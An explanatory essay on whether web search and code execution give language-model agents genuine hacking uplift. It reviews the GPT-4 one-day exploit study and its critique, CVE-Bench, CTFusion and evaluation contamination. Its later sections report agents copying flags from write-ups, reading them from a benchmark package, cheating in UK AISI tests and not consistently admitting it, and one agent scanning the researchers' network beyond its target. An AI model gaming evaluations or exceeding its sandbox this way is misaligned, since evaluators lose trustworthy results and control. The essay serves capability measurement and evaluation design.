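# Do live web search and code execution make language models better at hacking?

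## What do live search and code execution give a model, and what counts as uplift?

Offensive security is the practice of breaking into computer systems, whether by criminals for money or by hired testers to find weaknesses before criminals do. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain much of how this is done because their training text includes manuals, security advisories and accounts of past attacks. Developers have since connected the models to tools, two of which matter most for hacking. Live search lets a model query the public web and read pages while working on a task. Code execution lets it write, compile and run programs and read their output and errors. A model with both can finish attacks that a model limited to text cannot. People disagree about whether this is new hacking ability or a faster way to reuse exploits and skills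 that were already public and cheap.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot only returns text, so a person has to carry out any actions it suggests. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on automating authorised break-ins. It describes PentestGPT, a 2023 system in which the model kept track of the attack plan while a human operator ran every command and relayed the terminal's output back.

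An agent is a language model run in a loop without an operator. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. According to He and colleagues, scaffolds in the systems that followed PentestGPT gave models direct access to scanners, exploit frameworks and command-line shells.

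PentestGPT therefore had a kind of code execution, but only as fast as a person could type. "Text-only" can mean that nobody runs the model's output or that a person runs it for the model. An agent looks far more impressive when compared with a model whose output nobody runs.

### What each tool supplies

The value of search depends on how much is publicly known about a target's weakness. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or procedure for using it. Known vulnerabilities are listed in a public catalogue, and both the entry and the flaw are called a CVE. A publicly disclosed vulnerability is an n-day (some papers say "one-day"), and it stays dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Some n-days have a public exploit, which is published code or instructions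 that demonstrate an attack. If there is a public exploit, the attacker has to find it, adapt it and run it. If there is only a short description of the flaw, the attacker has to work out the exploit. With a zero-day, the attacker also has to find the flaw. Nearly every large AI developer treats finding zero-days as a major warning sign, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body.

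Live search lets a model find information about flaws that became public after its training cutoff, as well as ordinary reference material. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed logs of its own agent tests in 2025 and found that agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. On security tasks, they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers. Human players in hacking contests search too. They typically start by looking up the relevant class of vulnerability and related cases, as Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) point out in *CTFusion*. But search can also turn up other people's finished solutions. The source of a working exploit doesn't matter to a real attacker, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what the model can do.

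With code execution, a model can find out how its own exploit failed on a particular machine, which it can't look up on the web. An exploit that is almost right usually fails completely, for example because a memory address is wrong or a library version differs from the expected one. The model can then use the error to change the program and try again.

Logs of agents at work show that they rely heavily on code execution. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, labelled every step that six models took on 240 hacking exercises. Reconnaissance took up 52% of the steps and exploitation 15%. The most common exploitation technique, with a 40% share, was writing and running a script to solve the problem. *Capture the Flags* (2026) reports that agents used their tools chiefly to run Python programs they had written, and that tool use nearly doubled when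 the researchers made the tasks' source code more complex. The models used execution to find the relevant fragments of that code as well as to attack.

### How researchers keep score

Most of these measurements come from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises in which solving the problem reveals a secret string, the flag. The problems cover areas such as cryptography, web applications and the analysis of compiled programs. Some tests instead use a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. After a contest, players publish write-ups that explain how they solved a task and often include the flag. An agent that can reach a write-up can look up the solution, so the task is no longer a good test of its hacking ability. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for solving a test by reaching information that gives away its answer. If the training data is contaminated,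 the model has already learned the answer before the test begins, so cutting the internet connection does not help.

An automatic grader compares strings, so it gives the same credit for a flag however the agent got it. Milner and colleagues could confirm from the logs that an exploit came before the flag in only 62 to 87% of cases, depending on the collection of tasks. Copying does not explain all of the remaining cases. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled 9 from training.

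### Uplift over what?

Uplift is the rise in the chance of success, or the fall in cost, compared with the best alternative available without the tool. That alternative is the baseline. For the chance of success the formula is a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the tool) − P(success under the baseline)

Other researchers measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a ratio of the same form for attacks. The choice matters when the baseline is low. A rise from 1% to 5% is fivefold but only 4 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 90% is 40 points but less than twofold. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues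 interpret as a novel capability, meaning that people can now do something they could not do at all before. That is reasonable if the true success rate without AI is zero, but if twenty people try and all fail, their true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence.

Most of the disagreement about uplift comes from the choice of baseline, and at least three are in use. One is the same model without the tool. Removing one component and measuring what is lost is called an ablation, and it is the cleanest way to find out what search or code execution contributes. It is less useful for judging whether attackers are better off than before, because a chatbot without tools may not be something any attacker would have chosen.

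The baseline for measuring what AI adds to a person has to be a person with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues insist that the group without AI keep web search and documentation, since a comparison with people deprived of both would overstate what the model adds. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this general type, which the research institute RAND ran with 157 participants. On the easiest challenge, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically trained participants, but most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

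Another baseline is existing attack software, which includes scanners, and frameworks that come with working exploits. Amazon's safety policy includes this baseline in its threshold, which concerns uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) also limits concern to models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If a free program already carries out some attack in a minute, an agent that takes ten minutes provides no uplift on this baseline, though it may provide a great deal over the same model without tools. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members have not settled how much uplift would be "significant".

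Chance of success is also only half of the definition of uplift. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), separates capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which raises the scale and speed of attacks. Suppose an expert charges $2,000 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while an agent costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. Each success then costs an average of $2,500 with the expert and $50 with the agent. The agent is fifty times cheaper per success even though it fails far more often, provided that failed attempts do not alert the defender.

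### Four cells

Testing two tools requires four conditions: neither tool, search only, execution only, and both. P is the success rate in each condition, labeled with a first digit for search and a second for execution. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | No execution | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| No search | P00 = 5% | P01 = 25% |
| Search | P10 = 10% | P11 = 45% |

Search adds 5 points to a model that cannot run code and 20 points to one that can. Execution adds 20 points without search and 35 with it. The interaction term measures how far the pair exceeds the sum of its parts:

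P11 − P10 − P01 + P00 = 45 − 10 − 25 + 5 = 15 points

Neither tool accounts for these 15 points on its own. A plausible explanation is that the agent finds a description of a flaw through search, then has to run its exploit several times to get it working.

In the same invented example, search alone might instead score 40% because the answers to many tasks are online. With the other scores unchanged, the interaction would be 45 − 40 − 25 + 5 = −15. The tools would then be substitutes, and execution would add only 5 points to search. The agent with both tools scores 45% in either case, so that score alone can't distinguish the two situations.

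The sign of the interaction term can depend on whether it is calculated by subtracting or dividing. In the table, search doubles the success rate without execution and multiplies it by 1.8 with execution, so on a ratio scale each tool slightly reduces the other's benefit. The term is also noisy because it combines the sampling error of all four cells. With 40 independent attempts per cell (the number of tasks in Cybench, a standard CTF collection), the standard error on the table's 15 points would be about 12, too large to rule out zero.

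*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) comes close to the full design. It tests an agent that receives retrieved hints and works in an interactive environment, then removes one or the other. On one set of tasks, the agent solved 73% with both components and 61% without the interactive environment; without the hints, it solved 14 fewer tasks than with both. However, these components correspond only loosely to search and execution. The agent without the interactive environment still had a basic command line, so every condition allowed some code execution.

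Live search is even harder to isolate. An agent with a shell and open network access can fetch web pages even when the scaffold includes no search tool, and CAISI caught agents using their coding tools to look up published solutions this way. An "execution only" cell with an open network therefore gives the agent both tools. Cutting the connection fixes this but creates a smaller problem, because the agent also loses the packages and manuals that any human tester would use. For security tests, CAISI compromises by allowing package installation and access to a short list of approved sites. If an agent copies an answer from the web in a cell meant to exclude search, P01 rises and search looks less useful than it is.

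### New ability, or old ability made cheap?

Those who hold that the tools create ability base their argument on what a person can do with them. In a second RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) observe that unskilled attackers used to need malicious code prepared by better programmers even to exploit known vulnerabilities. An agent now writes such code on demand and runs it. On this view, it hardly matters that the knowledge was public, because novices could not use it. Code execution matters most to the argument because it replaces the skill of making a program work.

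The opposing view is that the novice didn't need to write anything, because public exploits and free attack software could already be downloaded. On this view, an agent that fetches and runs them saves labour without extending what attackers can do. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale. That finding is now out of date, because they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older model that solved 11 of 50 challenges. But the argument depends on whether attackers have a free alternative, so where they do, it would hold even for a much stronger model.

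I think the two camps are often considering different targets. If public exploits mostly run as published, the sceptics are right about n-days that have one. If the exploits usually need repair, then repair was the scarce skill, and an agent that can compile, fail and try again supplies it. An n-day without a public exploit is a better test than either, provided the agent cannot find an answer online and a person with the usual free tools attempts the same target. Fang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, in which GPT-4 attacked known vulnerabilities, was an early example of how difficult it is to test for uplift.

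## Did GPT-4 exploit known vulnerabilities in 2024, or find the exploits online?

In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 had broken into real software by itself. Ten days later Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, replied that the agent could have found most of the exploits on the web. We can't tell from the experiment who was right, because the agent had live search in every run and the researchers did not publish its logs.

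### The experiment

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software and rebuilt the vulnerable programs in a sandbox. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue. The other was ACIDRain, a database attack that two academics described in 2017. Most of the 15 were flaws in web applications, including SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. Eleven of the 15 became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, so the model can't have learned about them in training.

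The scaffold was only 91 lines of code. It gave the model a web browser, a terminal, web search results, a file editor and a code interpreter. The model also received the CVE description, a short public account of the flaw, and instructions to be creative and not give up. It made five attempts at each vulnerability, and the researchers judged by hand whether it had succeeded.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) at least once when given their descriptions, and 40% of its attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one (7%). Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions. Two free security programs, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none.

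Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. They also suggested that it might have an "emergent capability", meaning one that appears only in stronger models, but said this needed more investigation.

### Rohlf's objection

Rohlf had already criticised the same group's previous paper, in which GPT-4 attacked 15 test websites. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024), he complained that the researchers had not compared their agent with existing attack software. The April paper included that comparison, but Rohlf found a bigger problem in its diagram of the agent, which showed that the agent could search the web.

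*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) reports that public exploits were available for 11 of the vulnerabilities. The US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to all of them, and its entry was often the first Google result. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long. For alf.io, a ticket reservation system, the whole attack seemed to be requesting one web address and reading a secret key in the reply. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had proved useful for automation by combining other people's code and text, but he saw no evidence that it could produce an exploit of its own.

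Rohlf also objected to the secrecy. OpenAI had asked the researchers not to publish their prompts, but they offered to share them on request. He thought publication would have put nobody at risk, and that nobody could check the claim without the prompts, code and outputs. The outputs matter most because readers could use them, but not the prompts alone, to check whether the agent had opened a page with a working exploit before it attacked.

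Rohlf then gave GPT-4 only a CVE description. It failed because the description left out a detail of the target system that the public exploits supply. This is good evidence that the description was not enough in that case, but the missing detail belongs to a single flaw, in software for running containers, so he seems to have tested only one of the 15. He doesn't report how many times he tried or whether GPT-4 could run code, so his test may have removed code execution as well as search. That matters because an agent with a terminal might have found the missing detail by inspecting the machine or by trial and error.

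### What the published figures can settle

Of the four cells needed to separate the two tools, Fang and colleagues filled only the one with both. They varied the description instead.

| Test | CVE description | Live search | Code execution | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, main test | yes | yes | yes | 13 of 15 |
| Fang and colleagues, no description | no | yes | yes | 1 of 15 |
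| Rohlf's attempt | yes | no | not stated | 0, apparently of 1 |
| The missing test | yes | no | yes | unknown |

The fall from 87% to 7% without the vulnerability description is consistent with GPT-4 either writing the exploits itself or finding them online. An agent can use the description to understand what is wrong with the program and write an exploit, or to search for an existing one. Without it, the agent would struggle to do either.

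The weaker models' scores are harder for Rohlf to explain. Fang and colleagues ran all ten models in the same framework, so GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had the same search tool and access to the same public exploits as GPT-4, but they exploited nothing. If finding a few lines of code had been enough, one of them should have managed an easy target such as alf.io, so search alone was not sufficient. This doesn't show that GPT-4 devised its exploits, because the researchers also noticed that the weaker models were much worse at using tools, and a model that can't operate a browser will fail whether it copies an exploit or writes one.

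A simple count gives Fang and colleagues a little more support. GPT-4 exploited 13 vulnerabilities and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so GPT-4 exploited at least two for which he reported none. But four of the 15 vulnerabilities, including ACIDRain, were public before GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 exploited all four, and it may have learned how those attacks worked in training.

A public exploit did not guarantee success. One of the two failures was on Hertzbeat, a monitoring program whose advisory included a demonstration of the attack. The advisory was in Chinese, and Fang and colleagues suspected that the language had confused their agent. But when Rohlf gave the advisory to GPT-4, the model explained the text and the code in detail, so it could understand the exploit that the agent had failed to use.

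The cost figures suggest that Rohlf was right that the exploits were short. In an average run, GPT-4 read 347,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote only 1,700 across roughly two dozen actions, which left no room for a long program. Much of the effort went into navigating the target. In one successful attack on a WordPress plugin, GPT-4 spent 70 of its 100 actions navigating the website. Someone who had copied the exploit would also have had to do that navigation.

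The comparison with ZAP and Metasploit is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers couldn't run these programs on several of the vulnerabilities, such as those in Python packages. They also treated both programs as scanners, although Metasploit is better known as a collection of ready-made exploits. Testing Rohlf's argument would require comparing GPT-4 with a person who opens the database entry and follows the link, and neither side made that comparison.

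Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25 per vulnerability, assuming 30 minutes of work at $50 an hour. The agent cost $8.80 per successful exploit, which would pay for about ten and a half minutes of the expert's time. The agent was therefore cheaper only if the expert needed longer than that, which is far from obvious when the exploit is a few lines long and one click away.

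### The same group takes search away

Later in 2024, much of the same group tested agents on 14 web vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4's training data ended (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*). The flaws were already in the CVE catalogue, so the researchers simulated zero-days by not telling the agents what the vulnerabilities were. They checked by hand that the agents did not look them up through search engines or by any other means.

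They also replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try. A manager then passed the work to specialists, most of which handled one type of attack, such as SQL injection. The earlier agent had tended to keep trying one type of attack after it failed, whereas the planner could switch to another specialist.

The team exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. A lone GPT-4 agent without descriptions exploited about half as many within five attempts. Fang and colleagues' original agent, which received the descriptions, did up to 1.8 times as well as the team, or roughly 75%. That last figure can't fill the gap in the table because the original agent may have used search. It had a search tool, and Zhu and colleagues report their check only for the team.

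Four vulnerabilities appear in both papers, and two of them support opposite answers to this question. The first is in flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites. An attacker can change a site by tricking a logged-in administrator into opening a prepared page. The team found and exploited this flaw without a description of it or a web search. GPT-4 can't have learned of the flaw in training either, so it wrote this exploit rather than copying one, though the type of attack was familiar and the researchers had supplied a user account.

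The second is alf.io, the ticket reservation system. Fang and colleagues' agent had succeeded against it using the description and search. The team failed because the attack depends on a web address that appears neither on the site nor in the public documentation. An attacker who knows the address has almost nothing left to do, so the earlier agent probably succeeded because the description or a web page pointed it there.

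Zhu and colleagues also tested how much ordinary reference material helped. They gave each specialist five or six documents from the web, and removing them cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of 2.1. The paper calls the documents relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand". That more likely means the type of attack than the individual flaw, since the documents were assigned to specialists rather than targets. If so, an agent can gain a lot from reading the web without finding anyone's finished exploit.

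### CVE-Bench

The experiments used small samples of 14 and 15 vulnerabilities, and the researchers graded both by hand. The group's next project, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), was larger and graded automatically. It contains 40 critical-severity web vulnerabilities that became public in May and June 2024. An agent passes if it achieves any of eight results, such as crashing the site, stealing a file, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. The agent gets the CVE description in the "one-day" setting but not in the "zero-day" setting.

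The researchers tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, in three scaffolds with five attempts per task. According to the abstract, agents could exploit up to 13% of the vulnerabilities, or five of the 40. The paper is inconsistent about which setting the 13% figure refers to. The introduction gives it as the best result with descriptions, while the results section gives 13% without descriptions and 25% with them.

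Either figure is far below 87%. The most direct comparison is with the simplest of the three scaffolds, which runs a single agent in a loop, much as Fang and colleagues did. Given descriptions of the vulnerabilities, it exploited one in 40. The drop shows that 87% was not typical of critical web vulnerabilities, and it would be expected if the 2024 agent had owed most of its success to easy targets with exploits online. But the model, prompts, targets and grading had also changed, and CVE-Bench did not test search separately, so the comparison can't show how much of the 87% came from copying.

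Agents in CVE-Bench relied partly on free attack software. One scaffold included sqlmap, a program that has automated SQL injection for years. In one case, the agents used sqlmap to find a flaw in a billing system. They then tried 12 times to write the attack themselves, failed each time, and went back to sqlmap, which extracted the database. The model contributed by choosing the tool, running it and recognising what the output meant. An experienced tester would have done the same, though a novice might not have.

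A pass also doesn't always mean that the agent exploited the listed vulnerability. In a payroll program, one agent broke in through the login form, which had an easier flaw than the one the researchers had in mind. A real attacker would count this as a success, but it makes the scores a poor measure of whether agents can turn a particular CVE into an exploit.

### What later models score

Scores have risen since, although they depend heavily on the test conditions. *CyberEvolver* (2026) presents a system that rewrites its own scaffold after each failure. With Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, the system reached 37.5% without descriptions, using up to 16 versions of the scaffold per target. The best earlier results the paper cites for agents of this kind are 25% without descriptions and 30% with them. The gain did not come just from more attempts, since going from 4 to 16 with an unchanged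 scaffold added only 1.4% on average across the paper's four benchmarks.

OpenAI also runs CVE-Bench on its own models. It used 34 of the 40 tasks for GPT-5.5 because of technical problems with the rest, according to the system card, the safety report it published with the model in April 2026. The model got no description of the vulnerability and no source code. Its score is the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over three, which is a stricter measure than success in any of five attempts. However, OpenAI's security experts considered the vulnerabilities "relatively straightforward". GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than earlier models.

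It is not clear whether these models could search the web. OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention web search when describing the CVE-Bench test, but states elsewhere in the card that its results come from an "offline setting" unless otherwise noted. This could mean that the models had no internet connection, or only that OpenAI ran the tests separately from its live products.

The network setting matters less for this benchmark in 2026 than it would have in 2024. The vulnerabilities have been public since mid-2024, so a model released in 2026 has probably seen descriptions of them, and perhaps the exploits, in its training data. A high score shows that the model can break into these applications on its own, which GPT-4o mostly could not do, but not whether it worked out the attack or remembered it.

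Rohlf's criticism of the experiment has held up better than his broader claim, made in 2024, that there was little evidence that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic has since reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches, a test much closer to the one missing in 2024.

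## How much does live search add, once copied answers are removed?

In an experiment published in May 2026, adding web search nearly doubled an agent's score on old hacking exercises. The agent solved 62 more exercises with search, but its logs contained 63 copied flags. Without the copied answers, its success rate is roughly the same as it was without search. Search could still help more against other targets, because the models had probably read about many of these old exercises in training.

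### An agent that had to search first

The experiment comes from *CTFusion*, in which Lee and colleagues argue that old CTF tasks have become an unreliable test of agents. They started with D-CIPHER, an existing agent in which one model plans the attack and passes each job to a second model, which carries it out in a Linux shell. They then built D-CIPHER-WEB, a version that could also query public search engines and open the pages it found. Both versions attempted 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a collection from contests held between 2017 and 2023.

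The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out in 2024 and 2025. Each model had up to three attempts at a task, with about $3 of model usage per attempt, and the task counted as solved if any attempt found the correct flag. Averaged over the three models, the plain agent solved 12.59% of the tasks and the search agent solved 24.07%.

The researchers changed the agent's instructions as well as adding the search tool, so the gain of 11.5 percentage points comes from both together. The new instructions required every plan to begin with a web search, and an example plan had the agent research "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. The researchers defend this by saying that human players start with a search too. But players in a live contest can only look up the type of problem, because nobody has published the answer yet, whereas an agent that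 searches for "solutions" to a task from 2018 will find the published answer.

The plain agent also had a shell, so it may have been able to reach the web, but without a search engine it would have had to know or guess the address of a useful page.

### Taking out the copied answers

Three models each attempted 180 tasks, for a total of 540 model-task pairs. The plain agent solved 68 of these pairs and the search agent solved 130, a gain of 62.

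Lee and colleagues found 71 cases of what they call cheating in the search agent's logs. In 63 of them, the agent copied the flag from a web page or a code repository. Flags in a contest usually share a fixed format, so the agent could download a write-up and pick out the flag without using the explanation. In the other 8 cases, it used the write-up to work through the task. One agent installed a software package that gives researchers access to the benchmark, discovered that the package contained every flag in the collection, and printed the one it needed.

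The table shows how the search agent's score changes when the copied tasks are dropped and count as neither successes nor failures.

| | Solved | Pairs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 68 | 540 | 12.6% |
| Search agent, everything counted | 130 | 540 | 24.1% |
| Search agent, without the 63 copied flags | 67 | 477 | 14.0% |
| Search agent, without the 8 write-up cases either | 59 | 469 | 12.6% |

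On this calculation, search added 1.4 points if using a write-up counts as solving the task, and nothing if it doesn't. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points even if the pairs are independent, so the 1.4-point gain can't be distinguished from zero.

This estimate is rough because the published figures don't show which tasks the agent copied answers for. The table assumes that every logged case ended in a solve. The paper calls these cases cheating "attempts", so some may have failed. If so, the agent solved more tasks honestly than the table shows.

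The table also assumes that each case belongs to a different pair. With three attempts per pair, the 71 cases could have come from as few as 24 pairs. Dropping only those 24 would leave 106 honest solves out of 516, or 20.5%, a gain of about 8 points over the plain agent. However, successful copies are unlikely to share a pair. The plain agent's logs contain exactly 68 successful attempts for its 68 solved pairs, so the researchers seem to have stopped once an attempt succeeded. If they did the same with the search agent, a correct copied flag would have ended the attempts on that pair, and each successful copy would come from a different pair.

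A bigger uncertainty is whether the agent could have solved the copied tasks without finding the answers. It searched before doing anything else, so its runs on those tasks don't show this. If it could have solved all of them using ordinary reference pages, the whole gain of 62 would be a real benefit of search. But the plain agent solved only one task in eight, so it would be surprising if the search agent could have solved most of them. The researchers may also have missed some copying, in which case the score without copied answers would be even lower.

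Rerunning the search agent with the write-ups blocked would have replaced these assumptions with a measurement. Lee and colleagues came closest to this when they added an instruction telling the plain agent to ignore any prior knowledge of the task and rely on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together then solved 35 of 360 pairs instead of 49. Lee and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models had been recalling solutions from their training data. That is plausible, but the instruction forbade "any pre-trained knowledge", so a model that took it literally would also have avoided using general security knowledge. The difference of 14 solves could also be partly chance.

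### What search found when it didn't find the answer

The paper describes in detail one case where the agent used search without copying an answer. The task, from 2023, was a small program with a hidden function that prints the flag. The agent made a single broad query about common types of CTF challenge and how to solve them. The results were a Wikipedia article, a blog post on how beginners approach these contests, and a free CTF course. The agent read the course's material on how attackers take control of a running program, then inspected the task's program and found that user input could redirect it to the hidden function.

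Lee and colleagues conclude that search "contributed materially" to this solve. But they also describe how the plain agent solved the same task without search, by inspecting the program, finding the hidden function and exploiting the same flaw. Search gave the agent ideas that the model could already produce without it.

That may be typical of this benchmark. All of its tasks date from 2023 or earlier, and the training data of all three models runs into 2024 or 2025. Training could have taught the models most of what a task from 2019 requires, and they may even remember some of the write-ups that search would find. The benchmark therefore exaggerates the value of search because the answers are online, but also understates it because the tasks are older than the models.

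Reference material can matter more than this on newer targets. Zhu and colleagues' agents succeeded less than half as often per attempt without the reference documents. But the researchers had chosen those documents, and an agent that has to search for its own could easily benefit less.

Every page that an agent reads also uses up part of its budget, and a third of the plain agent's failed attempts ended because it reached the $3 limit. The search agent may therefore have failed some tasks that the plain agent solved, which would hide part of any benefit from search. The published totals give only the net change.

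### Live contests

Testing agents in contests that are still running avoids most of these problems, because the tasks are new and their answers are unlikely to be in the training data or on the web. CTFusion is mainly a system for entering agents in such contests without disturbing the scoreboard. In July and August 2025, Lee and colleagues used it to enter plain D-CIPHER and another agent, EnIGMA, in five contests. The two agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live tasks, compared with 14.4% of the old ones.

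The gap between 6.3% and 14.4% reflects some mixture of remembered solutions and harder tasks. The website CTFtime, which rates contests by weight, gave the live events an average of about 40 and the old ones about 32, so the live tasks were probably somewhat harder. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes. The gap doesn't measure what copying from the web adds, because D-CIPHER-WEB was not one of the agents in the live contests.

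Entering the search agent in the same contests would have been the best test of search without copied answers, because any improvement over plain D-CIPHER would have come from reference material, not someone else's solution. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 176 live tasks, or 528 model-task pairs across three models, of which plain D-CIPHER solved 28. If search had doubled that number, the difference would have been clearly distinguishable from chance, but a gain of one or two percentage points, which the old tasks suggest, would not have been.

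### How often agents copy when nobody tells them to search

In late 2025, CAISI reviewed its own logs of agents attempting the Cybench tasks with open internet access and found far less copying. Hamin and Edelman, who summarised the review for CAISI, report that agents solved a task by finding its solution online in at least 0.3% of the logs.

CAISI found only four such cases, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its older o3 model. If those are 0.3% of the logs, there were roughly 1,300 in total. The cases would be a larger share of successful runs, because the total includes failed runs. CAISI used a language model to search the logs and had people check what it found, so the four cases are reliable, but the model may have missed others. Nine other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1, had no detected cases.

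The rate is low even though the rules did not discourage copying. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench instructions had not told models they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs. But the agents had no reason to search at the start. They had to think of it themselves and do it through their coding tools.

A comparison with the same scaffold supports this explanation. Milner and colleagues ran plain D-CIPHER in 2026 with six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on four collections of tasks. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The logs contained an executed attack for 72.9% of these, and human reviewers accepted another 10.9% because the model had worked out the flag in its reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

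Very little of that remainder came from the web. In 151 cases, the flag was exposed in the files or systems given to the agent, which is a defect in the task. Another 17 cases involved memory or an outside source. Reviewers attributed 9 of these to memory, which leaves 8 flags that an agent looked up, or 0.8% of the total. So although only 62 to 87% of flags had a verified exploit behind them, depending on the collection, that range does not measure how many were copied from the internet.

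D-CIPHER copied flags far more often when it had a search tool and was told to begin by searching. In that setup, it copied flags in 63 cases while solving 130 pairs. Without the tool or the instruction, it looked up 8 flags out of 1,056, even though the models used were newer and much better at using a shell. Network problems may explain part of the difference, since some of Milner and colleagues' runs could not reach the addresses they needed.

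One of those runs shows why an agent might use the web without being told to. Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the website it was supposed to attack in a Cybench task, and it searched the local network for the target without finding it. It then took the flag from a write-up in the contest organisers' public code repository. The write-up explained the attack correctly, but the agent never carried out any of it. An ordinary grader would have recorded a success although the target was not running.

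More recent models sometimes try to cheat, though not always by searching. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed its hacking tests in July 2026 and found that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for answers. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the internet for solutions more than the others.

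These rates can't be compared directly with CAISI's 0.3% because they count attempts rather than successes and include every kind of rule-breaking. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected them. It also found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. Given these rates, an evaluator can't rely on agents to stay away from the answers. Asking them afterwards doesn't help much, because the models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

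Both sets of results for 2026 models measure how often agents take shortcuts, not how much they gain from honest search. The CTFusion estimate may not apply to these models either. A stronger model might make better use of a technical document, but it might also need the document less because it can already recall more technical information.

### Keeping search but hiding the answers

To measure how much search helps without copied answers, an evaluator has to leave search on but remove existing solutions from the results. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark called DeepRed. Each agent controlled an attacking machine on a private network that also contained the target. The agent could search the web through a separate tool, which removed direct references to the flag and to known write-ups from the results.

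The private network matters as much as the filter. CAISI's agents reached the web through their shells, where a filter on a search tool would have had no effect. In DeepRed, the attacking machine couldn't reach the web that way. The isolation failed once, when an agent kept working after its target had been shut down and began scanning the researchers' network. The researchers stopped it and fixed the fault.

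The filter seems to have worked. In a sample of runs that the researchers read, it had removed everything directly related to the challenges. But this kind of filter depends on a list of known write-ups, so it could miss a new one, or a forum post that gives away part of the solution. It also doesn't remove anything the model learned in training.

DeepRed's tasks were ten deliberately vulnerable machines of low to moderate difficulty. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the intermediate steps on average, and the weakest completed 5%. Al-Kaswan and colleagues concluded that the agents rarely lacked knowledge of the tools. Instead, they repeated commands that had already failed, lost track of earlier results, or gave up. Web search can do little to fix these problems, which fits the small gain that remains in the CTFusion data after copied answers are removed. The evidence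 is indirect, though, because the researchers did not run the agents with search turned off.

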